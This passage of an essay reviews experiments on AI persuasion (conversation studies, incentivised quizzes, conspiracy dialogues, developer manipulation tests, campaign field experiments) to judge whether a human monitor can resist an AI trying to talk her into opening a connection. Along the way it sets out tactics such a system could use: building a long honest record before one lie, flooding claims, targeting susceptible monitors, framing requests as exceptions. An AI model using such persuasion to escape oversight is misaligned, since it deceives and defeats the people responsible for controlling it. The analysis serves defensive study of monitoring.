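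Nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same, so it isn't certain that claims cause the persuasion. If they do, the reason matters for a gatekeeper. Listeners may take a long list of facts as a sign of a strong case. A technician who reads critically, or whose manager has told her to ignore sheer quantity, should then be much harder to move. Or a long list may be more likely to contain the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Volume would then be dangerous even with a very careful technician, because the system could list dozens of possible exceptions to her rule, and only one would have to seem to fit.

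The listeners were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. These listeners had no particular reason to check, but a technician who can't look up the claims may not do much better.

### Larger models and better training

With AI systems, researchers can also vary skill by comparing models of different sizes. For *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 24 models write messages of about 200 words and showed them to US adults in an experiment with 25,982 participants. The smallest model had 70 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and the researchers assumed that the largest had 300 billion. A message from a model of average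 size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as the largest ones, and no model did significantly better than human researchers who wrote messages. The best-fitting curve implied that a model ten times the size of the largest would move opinion by less than one additional point.

The likely explanation is that the largest models already had full marks on the only measured feature that predicted persuasiveness, which was whether their messages were legible, on topic and in favour of the side they were assigned. The steep part of the curve therefore mostly reflects the gap between models that could write a persuasive message and models that couldn't, and is little evidence of how a good persuader differs from a brilliant one. The experiment also used single short messages, so no model could gain an advantage by writing more.

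In conversation, more skilled persuaders can do better. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 models about 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model made it about 1.6 points more persuasive, so each additional unit of computation added less. Among the commercial models, size had no reliable effect. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently equal in size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

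The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. In one method, a second model, trained on earlier conversations, scored at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest score. This method added 2.3 points for open models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no measurable difference.

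Instructions mattered about as much as this training. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to use the patient questioning that canvassers call deep canvassing, did worse than that basic instruction. Giving the model the listener's initial views and personal details added only 0.4 points. Each additional claim was associated with an average gain of 0.3 points, which fits the middle of the logarithmic curve above.

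Accuracy fell as persuasion improved. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since explicitly telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. More likely, a model that makes many claims quickly gets more of them wrong. If so, a monitor who can check claims has a better chance of catching a system that relies on making many of them.

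The best combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. The newer models in the 2026 experiments reached 13.9 without special training. The two sets of experiments used different issues and control groups, so the small gap between 15.9 and 13.9 is weak evidence of a real difference. But in neither set did a single conversation move ordinary listeners by much more than 16 points on average.

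Older studies found that AI was, on average, no more persuasive than humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. The search ended in May 2025, and many of the comparisons used single messages or models as old as GPT-3. Results also varied widely between studies. Because the persuaders differed so much, we can infer little from the average about what the best current system can do in a long conversation.

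### When volume doesn't help

Other experiments give reasons to doubt that skill consists only of supplying more information. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The same instruction to argue with information made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's models less so. GPT-5 raised the share of people on its side by 20 points with a plain instruction and by only 11 with the information one. In the second experiment, how far opinions shifted was unrelated to the use of sources and numbers but strongly related to suggestions of concrete action, such as calling a representative. The shifts may have prompted the suggestions, since a model is probably more likely to suggest action once the listener is starting to agree. The measure of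 evidence was also a rating rather than a count of claims, and the experiments covered only two issues, but they do show that an instruction that makes one model more persuasive can make another less so.

Information may also affect people's actions less than their opinions. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues again found that supplying information drove the changes in attitude, but they found no evidence that it got people to act.

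One might expect an expert persuader to find out what the listener knows and wants, and to choose arguments accordingly. The evidence that tailoring helps AI is thin. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. (The much larger UK experiments did find that conversations beat single messages, by 41% for GPT-4o.)

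*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that tests this directly. The target chooses among three proposals and knows only some of the facts about them. The persuader knows all the facts and wants the target to choose one particular proposal. That proposal becomes the target's best choice if the target learns two specific facts, but a different one is best if the target learns everything, so a persuader who reveals everything loses. In the harder version, the persuader also has to ask what the target knows and values.

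The first target was a computer program that always chose the best proposal given the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and charm and rhetoric could not affect it. In the harder version, OpenAI's o3 model won 6% of its games against this program and human persuaders won 29%. When the researchers showed the persuaders what the program knew and valued, o3 won 65% and the humans 22%. So o3 could pick the right facts when it had this information, but was bad at finding it out for itself.

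The researchers then replaced the program with people, who received assigned values and earned a bonus for choosing the best proposal. In the harder version, o3 now won 51% of its games and the human persuaders won 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. o3 averaged fewer than one question every two games, and the information in its conversations would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. People were easier to persuade because they volunteered what they wanted, and perhaps because they were willing to choose the persuader's proposal when doing so didn't leave them worse off. Even so, they never ended up with a worse choice than the program would have made.

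The ranking of persuaders therefore changed with the kind of listener. So a gatekeeper may be able to make a persuader less effective by telling it less. If the technician refuses without explaining which part of the story she doubts, or what would count as an exception, the system has to guess. But the program is only a partial model of her, because it believed every fact it heard. The sample was also small. The researchers had to drop 182 of the 413 games with assigned values because the target's first choice didn't fit those values. o3 also dates from April 2025, so today's models may well be better at asking questions.

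### Listeners who start out opposed

Disagreement was the only kind of wariness that varied much in the UK experiments, and it did not reduce the advantage of greater skill. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI led human persuaders by 8.7 points among listeners a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement, and by 3.7 points among those three quarters of the way up. Part of this difference may arise because people who already agree have little room to move. But if opposition made people insensitive to skill, we would expect the AI's lead to be smaller among opponents.

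Similarly, the AI got 48% of opponents to change sides, 16.5 points above the human persuaders' average. In the *Levers* experiments, the best combination of model, training and instructions moved people who initially disagreed by an estimated 26.1 points, compared with 15.2 for the average combination. This gain of roughly 70% was about the same as the percentage gain for listeners in general.

The AI's lead was slightly smaller among listeners who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). Of the fourteen characteristics the researchers tested, only initial attitude and knowledge made a reliable difference to the lead.

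### Money, and the months afterwards

Attitudes are easy to change, so the researchers also tested whether the AI's lead extended to giving money. They recruited 18 canvassers from the same fundraising firm, which had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and had them compete with Claude Opus 4.6 for donations to that charity. Each listener had a £1 bonus and could give away any part of it. The AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

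The AI's threefold advantage looks smaller when measured by how many people gave. The share of listeners who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher for the AI than for the canvassers, and much of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. A gatekeeper's decision is closer to choosing whether to give than choosing how much. The donors also hadn't been told to keep their money, and the most they could lose was a pound they had just been given. The experiment didn't include a slowed version of the AI, so it can't show whether volume mattered.

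The AI's lead in changing attitudes had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 by the follow-up survey, typically ten months later. The AI kept 1.9 points of its effect, while the humans' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift. A system trying to make its monitor more receptive over several months would therefore have to keep persuading it. Even that may not be enough, as the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) suggests.

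### Listeners with nothing to guard

The listeners in the UK experiments were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and no one had told them to refuse anything. The researchers also excluded people who failed a check on whether they were engaging with the conversation. That makes sense in a study of persuasion, but it could exclude people who protect themselves by not engaging.

The experiments therefore don't show how much the AI's extra skill would gain against the technician, but they allow a rough illustration. Among initial opponents, the AI's odds of changing a listener's mind were 1.8 to 2.9 times those of the human groups. Suppose a human expert would persuade the technician to open the connection in 1% of attempts. If wariness only shifts the logistic curve, the same advantage would give the AI a success rate of about 1.8–2.9%. Over a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at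 least one success would rise from 63% for the expert to 84–95% for the AI. If wariness instead makes the technician a fifth as sensitive to skill, the AI's success rate would be only 1.1–1.2%, and its chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 67–71%.

The results for willing listeners fit both possibilities equally well. To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers need to test listeners who have a reason to resist. Quiz takers who earn money for correct answers partly meet that requirement.

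## Experiments on listeners with a reason to resist

### Paid to be right

The quiz experiment that *Import AI* described comes from *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Of the 1,242 people recruited through Prolific, 888 took a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, and the rest served as persuaders. Some quiz takers worked alone, and others chatted with either a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

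The researchers told quiz takers that their partner could be a human or an AI, and that the partner's input "may or may not be helpful." This was a mild warning, and quiz takers could do little to act on it because the rules banned web searches and AI tools. They had to judge each argument by what they already knew.

Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a human did. Many of these errors would have happened without any persuasion, since people who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the answers wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

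| Quiz taker's partner | Partner argues for the right answer | Partner argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2 | 70.2 |
| Human | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |

Claude's false arguments therefore cost quiz takers 15.1 percentage points of accuracy, about twice the 7.8 points that human persuaders cost them.

These quiz takers were paid to be right, but they followed true arguments only slightly more readily than false ones. Claude about doubled the odds of a correct answer when it argued for that answer, and about halved them when it argued against it. Human persuaders raised the odds by a factor of about 1.5 and lowered them by a factor of about 1.4. What people already knew still protected them, and they answered correctly more than half the time even when Claude argued against the right answer. But they don't seem to have been very good at telling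 honest arguments from dishonest ones during the chat.

It isn't clear whether the money made quiz takers warier, because all of them earned money for accuracy and there is no unrewarded group to compare them with. Liu and colleagues also point out that quiz takers had no prior reason to distrust their partner and probably risked little socially by changing their minds.

Some quiz takers were much easier for Claude to mislead than others. Each faced only about five false arguments, so luck alone would have given the rates at which individuals were misled a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, but the actual figure was 32. An organisation that chose its monitors without testing them would presumably get some who are easily misled and some who are not.

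Claude's odds of getting a quiz taker to choose the wrong answer were about 1.5 times those of the human persuaders. In the UK experiments, the AI's odds of changing an opponent's mind were 1.8 to 2.9 times those of the human groups. The smaller advantage in the quiz might mean people are less sensitive to skill when they have money at stake, but it might also reflect a weaker AI, since the quiz used a version of Claude from October 2024.

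In a follow-up by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek v3, another model from 2024, got people to choose the wrong answer 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for the earlier human persuaders on similar questions. Nobody seems to have repeated the quiz with a 2026 model. The closest later test is the game in which OpenAI's o3 competed with human persuaders for listeners who earned a bonus for choosing well. o3's lead could have been due to chance.

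### After a listener catches a lie

Claude's advantage over human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. On the first question, quiz takers followed Claude about 13 points more often than they followed a human. The gap closed by about one point with each question after that, so it was about 4 points by the tenth. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. DeepSeek's influence declined similarly, while the human persuaders' influence stayed the same.

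Liu and colleagues then looked at people who had seen through a false argument, meaning they were still at least 80% confident of the right answer after their partner had argued for the wrong one. The table shows how often quiz takers went along with their partner, whether the advice was true or false, before and after seeing through a false argument.

| Partner | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
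| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.6 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 67.0 | 57.4 |
| Human | 60.0 | 59.1 |

Claude's lead over the human persuaders fell from 12.6 points to 1.4, which looks like strong support for the claim that wariness lowers the return to skill. The lead nearly vanished in odds as well as in percentage points, so a logistic curve that merely shifted to the right for everyone couldn't explain the drop.

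But seeing through Claude made people much more suspicious, while seeing through a human had little effect. This fits better with the idea that listeners become warier as the persuader becomes more skilled, or at least more conspicuous.

The comparison was exploratory, and people weren't randomly assigned to catch a lie. Those who caught one probably already knew more, which would have made them harder to mislead later too. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same should have happened with human persuaders.

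Claude was more conspicuous than the humans. It wrote about 70 words per question, while the humans wrote 14, and it used more words like "absolutely" and "definitely", which statistically accounted for part of its advantage. Another AI model that graded the chats also detected more repetitive rhetoric in Claude's messages. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may resist an argument once its features stand out enough to look like persuasive tactics, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts. Great confidence may also make a speaker less persuasive once the listener knows that it is sometimes misplaced.

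The technician may get less useful practice than the quiz takers did. In the quiz, Claude had to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, including on questions where the quiz taker already knew the right one. A system with its own aims could choose when to lie, for example by reporting accurately on the backups for a year and then lying once about something she can't check. Quiz takers did not become significantly less willing to follow Claude's true advice, so a long honest record would probably preserve her trust until the lie.

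### People with a belief to defend

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories, a group with a reputation for being immune to evidence. Each discussed their theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. That would take someone from 80% sure to 64% sure, so a typical believer became less certain without giving up the theory.

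This experiment is good evidence that commitment alone doesn't make people impossible to persuade. But the facts generally supported the AI's position, and the experiment didn't compare persuaders of different skill.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that tested whether AI can promote conspiracy theories as well as it can refute them. Each participant named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, with the side chosen at random. The researchers chose uncertain people because firm believers and firm sceptics differ in many other ways. So these participants were less wary than the believers in the 2024 experiment, but the AI they talked to was allowed to lie.

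In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when arguing against it. The ordinary version changed belief about as much as this one in both directions. The last experiment used newer models. The table gives the average change in belief, and the share of the AI's claims that were false when it argued for the theory.

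| Model | Arguing for | Arguing against | False claims when arguing for (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (ordinary version) | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82 |

Claude lied about half as often as Gemini and Grok but raised belief at least as much. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so its listeners ended up 14.0 points less convinced of it. The newer models had larger effects than GPT-4o, but the experiments recruited separate samples and differed in other ways, so skill may explain only part of the difference.

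Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its effect when promoting a theory to 4.5 points, but it remained almost as good at refuting one. The effect fell partly because in some conversations the model gave up promoting the theory and argued against it. But promoting a theory didn't depend on telling many lies. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, both the stripped-down and the ordinary versions of GPT-4o still raised belief by about 11 points. They could do this by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A monitor who checked every statement in such a conversation might find no errors and still reach a false conclusion.

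Participants were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, they also wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, that share rose by less than 9 points, and neither increase was clearly different from zero.

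Costello and colleagues suggest that people take more care over claims that could damage their reputation. A gatekeeper who knows that others will review her decision might be careful for the same reason, since opening the connection because of a false story would reflect badly on her. But the posts were hypothetical, and a private request at four in the morning threatens her reputation less than a public post does.

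False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the AI's false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Such a correction helps a gatekeeper only if it comes before she acts.

People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Across all four experiments, belief change differed by 17.5 points between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it, even among the quarter who were hardest to persuade. Among the quarter who were easiest to persuade, the difference was 39.1 points.

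*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) also links being easier to persuade with trust in AI, as well as with agreeableness, extraversion and a higher need for cognition. The last of these contradicts the finding, mentioned earlier, that people with a higher need for cognition were harder to mislead, so it would be rash to choose monitors by how much they enjoy thinking.

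### Professionals who check the answers

Consultants are paid partly to find flaws in other people's analysis. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers examined all 4,339 of the consultants' prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies.

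When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it with more statistics. If the consultant kept pushing, the model apologised, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but kept its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims to credibility and attempts at rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

Their account doesn't include how often the consultants gave in, the figure that matters most for a gatekeeper. They also made no comparison with a weaker persuader or with people who accepted the first answer. The number of consultants is unclear too. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts it at 244, not 72. The two figures could both be right if 244 people took part and only 72 tried to check the model's answers.

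The education writer Stephen Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that a business case like this may have no correct answer. A consultant might well defend the same recommendation too if their professor challenged it. Downes adds that a model asked to validate its answer will naturally respond as people do to the same request. This seems fair, since some of what the researchers classified as persuasion may be what the consultants asked for.

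Still, the study identifies a practical problem with questioning a persuader directly, because each "are you sure?" gives it another chance to supply facts. In the UK experiments, each doubling of the number of claims was associated with about 1.7 more points of persuasion, so a sceptic who keeps the conversation going may expose herself to more persuasion than someone who gives up early. Asking the system whether the backup is really failing is therefore a poor check for the technician, who would do much better to look at the backup server herself.

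The consultants' scepticism also differed from hers, because they wanted a good recommendation and the AI was there to help them find it. They had reason to doubt its answer, but they had no reason to treat it as an opponent and had not been told to refuse.

### Arguing back

People often resist persuasion by thinking of objections. Experiments in Tomaino's *From People to Prompts* (2026) suggest that people do this less with an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed their partner was a chatbot, and others believed it was another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

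The researchers think this happens because arguing with a machine seems pointless. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said that it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance. When another person disagrees with us, we often want to change their mind, and trying to do so makes us rehearse our own reasons. If we don't expect to change an AI's mind, we may not rehearse them.

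Two other experiments found no such difference. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes one with nearly 1,000 participants, in which conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracies whether participants thought their partner was a human or an AI. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that 200 people who discussed civil policy in Hebrew changed their opinions by similar amounts with human and AI partners. This comparison is less direct because the human partners wrote their own arguments, so a difference in argument quality could have hidden the effect of knowing that the partner was an AI.

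The topics may explain the disagreement. Anyone can think of reasons to exercise in the morning, so a listener who doesn't bother to gives up a real defence. Few people can answer a detailed claim about a building's collapse, whoever makes it, so they have less to give up. If so, the effect would be strongest for people with good counterarguments available, who should include trained monitors. This is only a guess, and Tomaino's account doesn't include the size of the effect.

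A monitor who knows that she is dealing with an AI might therefore rehearse fewer of her reasons for refusing. But the protection presumably comes from thinking of the objections rather than typing them, so she could silently remind herself why the rule exists and get the benefit without telling the AI which argument to try next. Labels that identify an AI, and training in how AI works, could make people rehearse their reasons more or less, but Tomaino's experiments didn't test any training.

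### How developers test for manipulation

In nine studies, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They then either talked to the model for at least five exchanges or read information cards, and divided the money again. In some conversations, the researchers gave the model a hidden goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. In others, they gave it the same goal but told it not to deceive or make things up.

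Some participants in these studies started out favouring the opposite choice, which is a simple form of resistance. The table gives the approximate percentage of them who ended up on the side that the model or the cards favoured.

| Subject | Information cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Finance | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Health | 46 | 41 | 55 |

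Moving from 49 to 51 on a 100-point scale counts as changing sides, so some of these changes are tiny. But talking to the AI clearly had more effect than reading slanted material in policy and finance, and instructions to manipulate clearly increased the AI's effect only in health. The researchers suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have made those conversations less engaging. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

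In the finance studies, participants could keep a small bonus or invest it in the strategy they had chosen, believing it could double or lose half its value. About 62% of those who had talked to the manipulative AI invested some of it, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. But participants learned about the bonus only after their strategy was final, so while they were talking to the AI, they had no reason to think a bad choice would cost them anything.

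Akbulut and colleagues also checked which tactics correlated with success in the policy conversations. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on an outside group and doubts about the reliability of other sources were associated with more. The model may have used guilt and fear mainly when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't show that those tactics backfired. The correlations suggest that a monitor shouldn't watch only for emotional pressure. A system that calmly tells the technician her manager is often wrong about backups may be more dangerous than one that tries to frighten her or make her feel guilty.

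None of these participants expected manipulation. In finance and health, the researchers told them they were testing a new investment or health platform. That suits a study of how a chatbot might mislead ordinary users, but it is the opposite of forewarning.

The researchers deliberately varied resistance, but only among simulated users. A language model played people with high or low expertise who were inclined either to accept the AI's advice or to challenge it. The researchers measured how often Gemini used manipulative tactics in these conversations, not how often the tactics worked, so they did not test whether resistant people were harder to persuade. When instructed to manipulate, Gemini used these tactics in 64.5% of its replies to simulated users and 30.3% of its replies to real people.

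Another kind of test measures whether a model will try to persuade at all. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused to argue for clearly harmful acts, while Gemini 3 Pro almost always complied. GPT-5.1 and Claude refused only 15–20% of the time on conspiracies and on undermining human control. The latter topic is close to what a system would argue to escape its monitor. But this kind of test doesn't measure whether a human listener would agree.

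Kowal and colleagues also criticise an earlier Google test that directly examined what a more capable persuader gains, by comparing Gemini 3 Pro with its predecessor. Google reported no evidence that the new model was better at manipulating people. Yet the estimated odds of getting someone to change sides were more than twice as high with the new model. Unfortunately, the sample was small, and the margins of error were so wide that the result was consistent with either a large increase or none.

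Persuasion seems to have a low priority at OpenAI. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has seven points, on subjects such as hacking ability, resistance to misuse and monitoring, but none on the model's ability to persuade people. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe risks it tracks. Some of its earlier persuasion tests were contests between two AI models, including one in which a model tried to talk another into giving it money. Such contests are easy to repeat with each new model, but the results depend on how closely the model being persuaded resembles a person.

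In 2024, Anthropic's researchers tested persuasion by having people rate a claim, read an argument for it and rate it again. Liu and colleagues note that each new generation of models proved more persuasive than the last. The test compared persuaders of increasing skill, but its readers had no training and weren't told to keep their original view. None of these company tests measured persuasion on people who had been trained to refuse.

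### No gatekeepers yet

The listeners in all these experiments were free to agree, and the quiz takers and consultants did best by staying open to good arguments, whereas the technician has been told to refuse. To recreate the technician's position, researchers would have to tell a quiz taker to give answer A to a certain question whatever anyone says, warn her that her partner will try to talk her out of it, and cancel her whole payment if she gives in. They would also have to train her to recognise the likely arguments and randomly assign her a weak, good or excellent persuader. Liu and colleagues came closest to this range of persuaders, using paid amateurs and an AI that outperformed them, but their listeners had only a general caution and a reason to want the truth.

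People who sign up for a paid conversation may also be easier to persuade than people who would never agree to one. In Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, a researcher asks whether persuasive AI tools will reach the people most resistant to persuasion.

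## Field experiments with voters, from campaign advertising to chatbots

Election campaigns try to persuade people who never agreed to listen. Voters throw away leaflets, shut the door and leave the room during advertisements, and many of those who do listen chose a side years ago. Political scientists study this with field experiments, in which a campaign contacts a randomly chosen part of its voter list and researchers use surveys or official results to compare how that group and the rest vote. The effects are usually close to zero, but this alone doesn't show that persuasive skill counts for little outside the laboratory. Only voters' resistance to the message would help the technician, and a campaign can also fail because voters never receive it.

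### Minimal effects

The idea that campaigns change few minds goes back to *The People's Choice* (1944), a study of the 1940 US presidential election. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed a panel of 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, up to seven times between May and November. Only about 8% switched from one party to the other, while over half kept their original preference. Joseph Klapper reviewed this and later research in *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) and concluded that the mass media mostly reinforce existing opinions, a position that became known as the minimal-effects view.

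These early studies couldn't separate resistance from lack of exposure. In Erie County, the people who followed the campaign most closely had usually made up their minds, and they mostly read and listened to their own side. In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland used such self-selection to explain why laboratory experiments found much larger effects than surveys of the public did. Experimenters choose who hears a message, but outside the laboratory people choose for themselves, and those who listen tend to agree already.

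Random assignment partly solves this problem because the campaign chooses whom to approach. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments and found an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact about tenfold, and again found an average effect of zero.

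Lack of exposure can't fully explain this result. Canvassers deliver the message to the people they speak with, and if those conversations had won votes, the average effect across everyone on the list would also have been above zero, though smaller and harder to detect. But HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes* quotes Kalla and Broockman as saying that candidates can still win votes by changing their positions, revealing information or influencing news coverage. They had less evidence on television and online advertising, but guessed that its effect was also zero.

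Campaign advertisements have a small effect when people have to watch them. *The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments with 34,000 people, run over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week, a new sample of Americans watched either campaign advertisements or one for car insurance. The 49 campaign advertisements moved candidate ratings by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

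*Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*, a later correction, reports that 91–96% of the viewers asked in these experiments remembered seeing a campaign advertisement. So most of them took in the message and didn't change their minds. They had also already heard a great deal about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and one more short advertisement is a weaker attempt at persuasion than a conversation.

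Outside surveys, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested digital advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times, and measured the Democrats' vote share in each precinct. They estimated a small effect, with enough precision to make a large one unlikely.

### When campaigns do change minds

Kalla and Broockman found persuasive effects in general elections in only two rare circumstances. Campaigns that reached voters long before election day could change their views, but the change faded. Campaigns could also win votes when a candidate had taken an unusually unpopular position and the campaign made an unusual effort to find the voters who would care. Todd Rogers and David Nickerson studied such a case in Oregon's 2008 Senate race, in which an abortion-rights group identified voters who shared its view and then told them that the incumbent did not.

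Effects also seem larger in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, where voters have no party label to rely on. Klapper had similarly thought that the mass media were quite good at creating opinions on new issues. A party label saves a voter from weighing the arguments, and the technician's rule may do the same for her. If so, the rule protects her best while she thinks it settles the matter, and a persuader could gain by presenting its request as something new that the rule doesn't cover.

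Working America, a canvassing organisation linked to US trade unions, used early experiments to find out which kinds of voters its canvassers could persuade, and then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this won 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. The canvassers were talking to different people, and presumably argued no better than before. An AI system that can approach many monitors might likewise gain by learning which of them tend to give in.

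The best-known exception is deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences and listens without judging. Broockman and Kalla tested it in Miami in 2015, with conversations of about ten minutes on prejudice against transgender people. Voters became more accepting, and the change lasted at least three months. But the researchers had to write to about 68,000 voters to get those conversations. About 1,800 completed a first survey, and 501 of them came to the door. Many of the 501 had probably thought little about the subject before, and nobody had told them to refuse anything.

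### How much a better message gains

If persuasive skill mattered much in campaigns, some advertisements should work far better than others. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found little sign that they do. Attacks worked about as well as praise, the sponsor made no clear difference, and effects varied between advertisements by no more than chance could explain. One advertisement shown just before the election seemed to move ratings by 0.43 points, nearly nine times the average, but with 59 fairly small experiments, a few such results are likely even if every advertisement is equally effective. Anyone who saw only those results could easily have credited the advertisements' makers with rare talent.

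A larger collection of experiments did find real differences between advertisements. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on over 500,000 people. The data included every experiment of this kind that the testing company ran, so selective publication could not distort the results. The table shows the average effect on voting intentions, measured straight after viewing, and the estimated standard deviation of the advertisements' true effects, with chance variation removed.

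| Elections | Average effect (pp) | Standard deviation between advertisements (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, Congress and state offices | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, Congress and state offices | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidency | 0.8 | 0.3 |

On average, the standard deviation was about half the size of the effect, so advertisements were commonly 50% better or worse than average. If effects follow a normal distribution, a campaign that could reliably pick the best of ten advertisements would persuade nearly 80% more people than one that picked at random. In the presidential race, though, that gain is only about half a percentage point.

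The standard deviation shows how much more a better message persuades the same kind of audience, so it roughly measures the return to skill. It was about four times as large in 2018 as in the 2020 presidential race, where nearly everyone already had an opinion of Trump. We would expect this if settled opinions lower the return to skill. But the standard deviation fell only from about 60% to 40% of the average effect, and the three sets of elections also differed in their advertisements and survey methods. The pattern also doesn't show which kind of wary listener these voters resembled, since a committed partisan may be insensitive to evidence or may just be at the flat end of an ordinary logistic curve.

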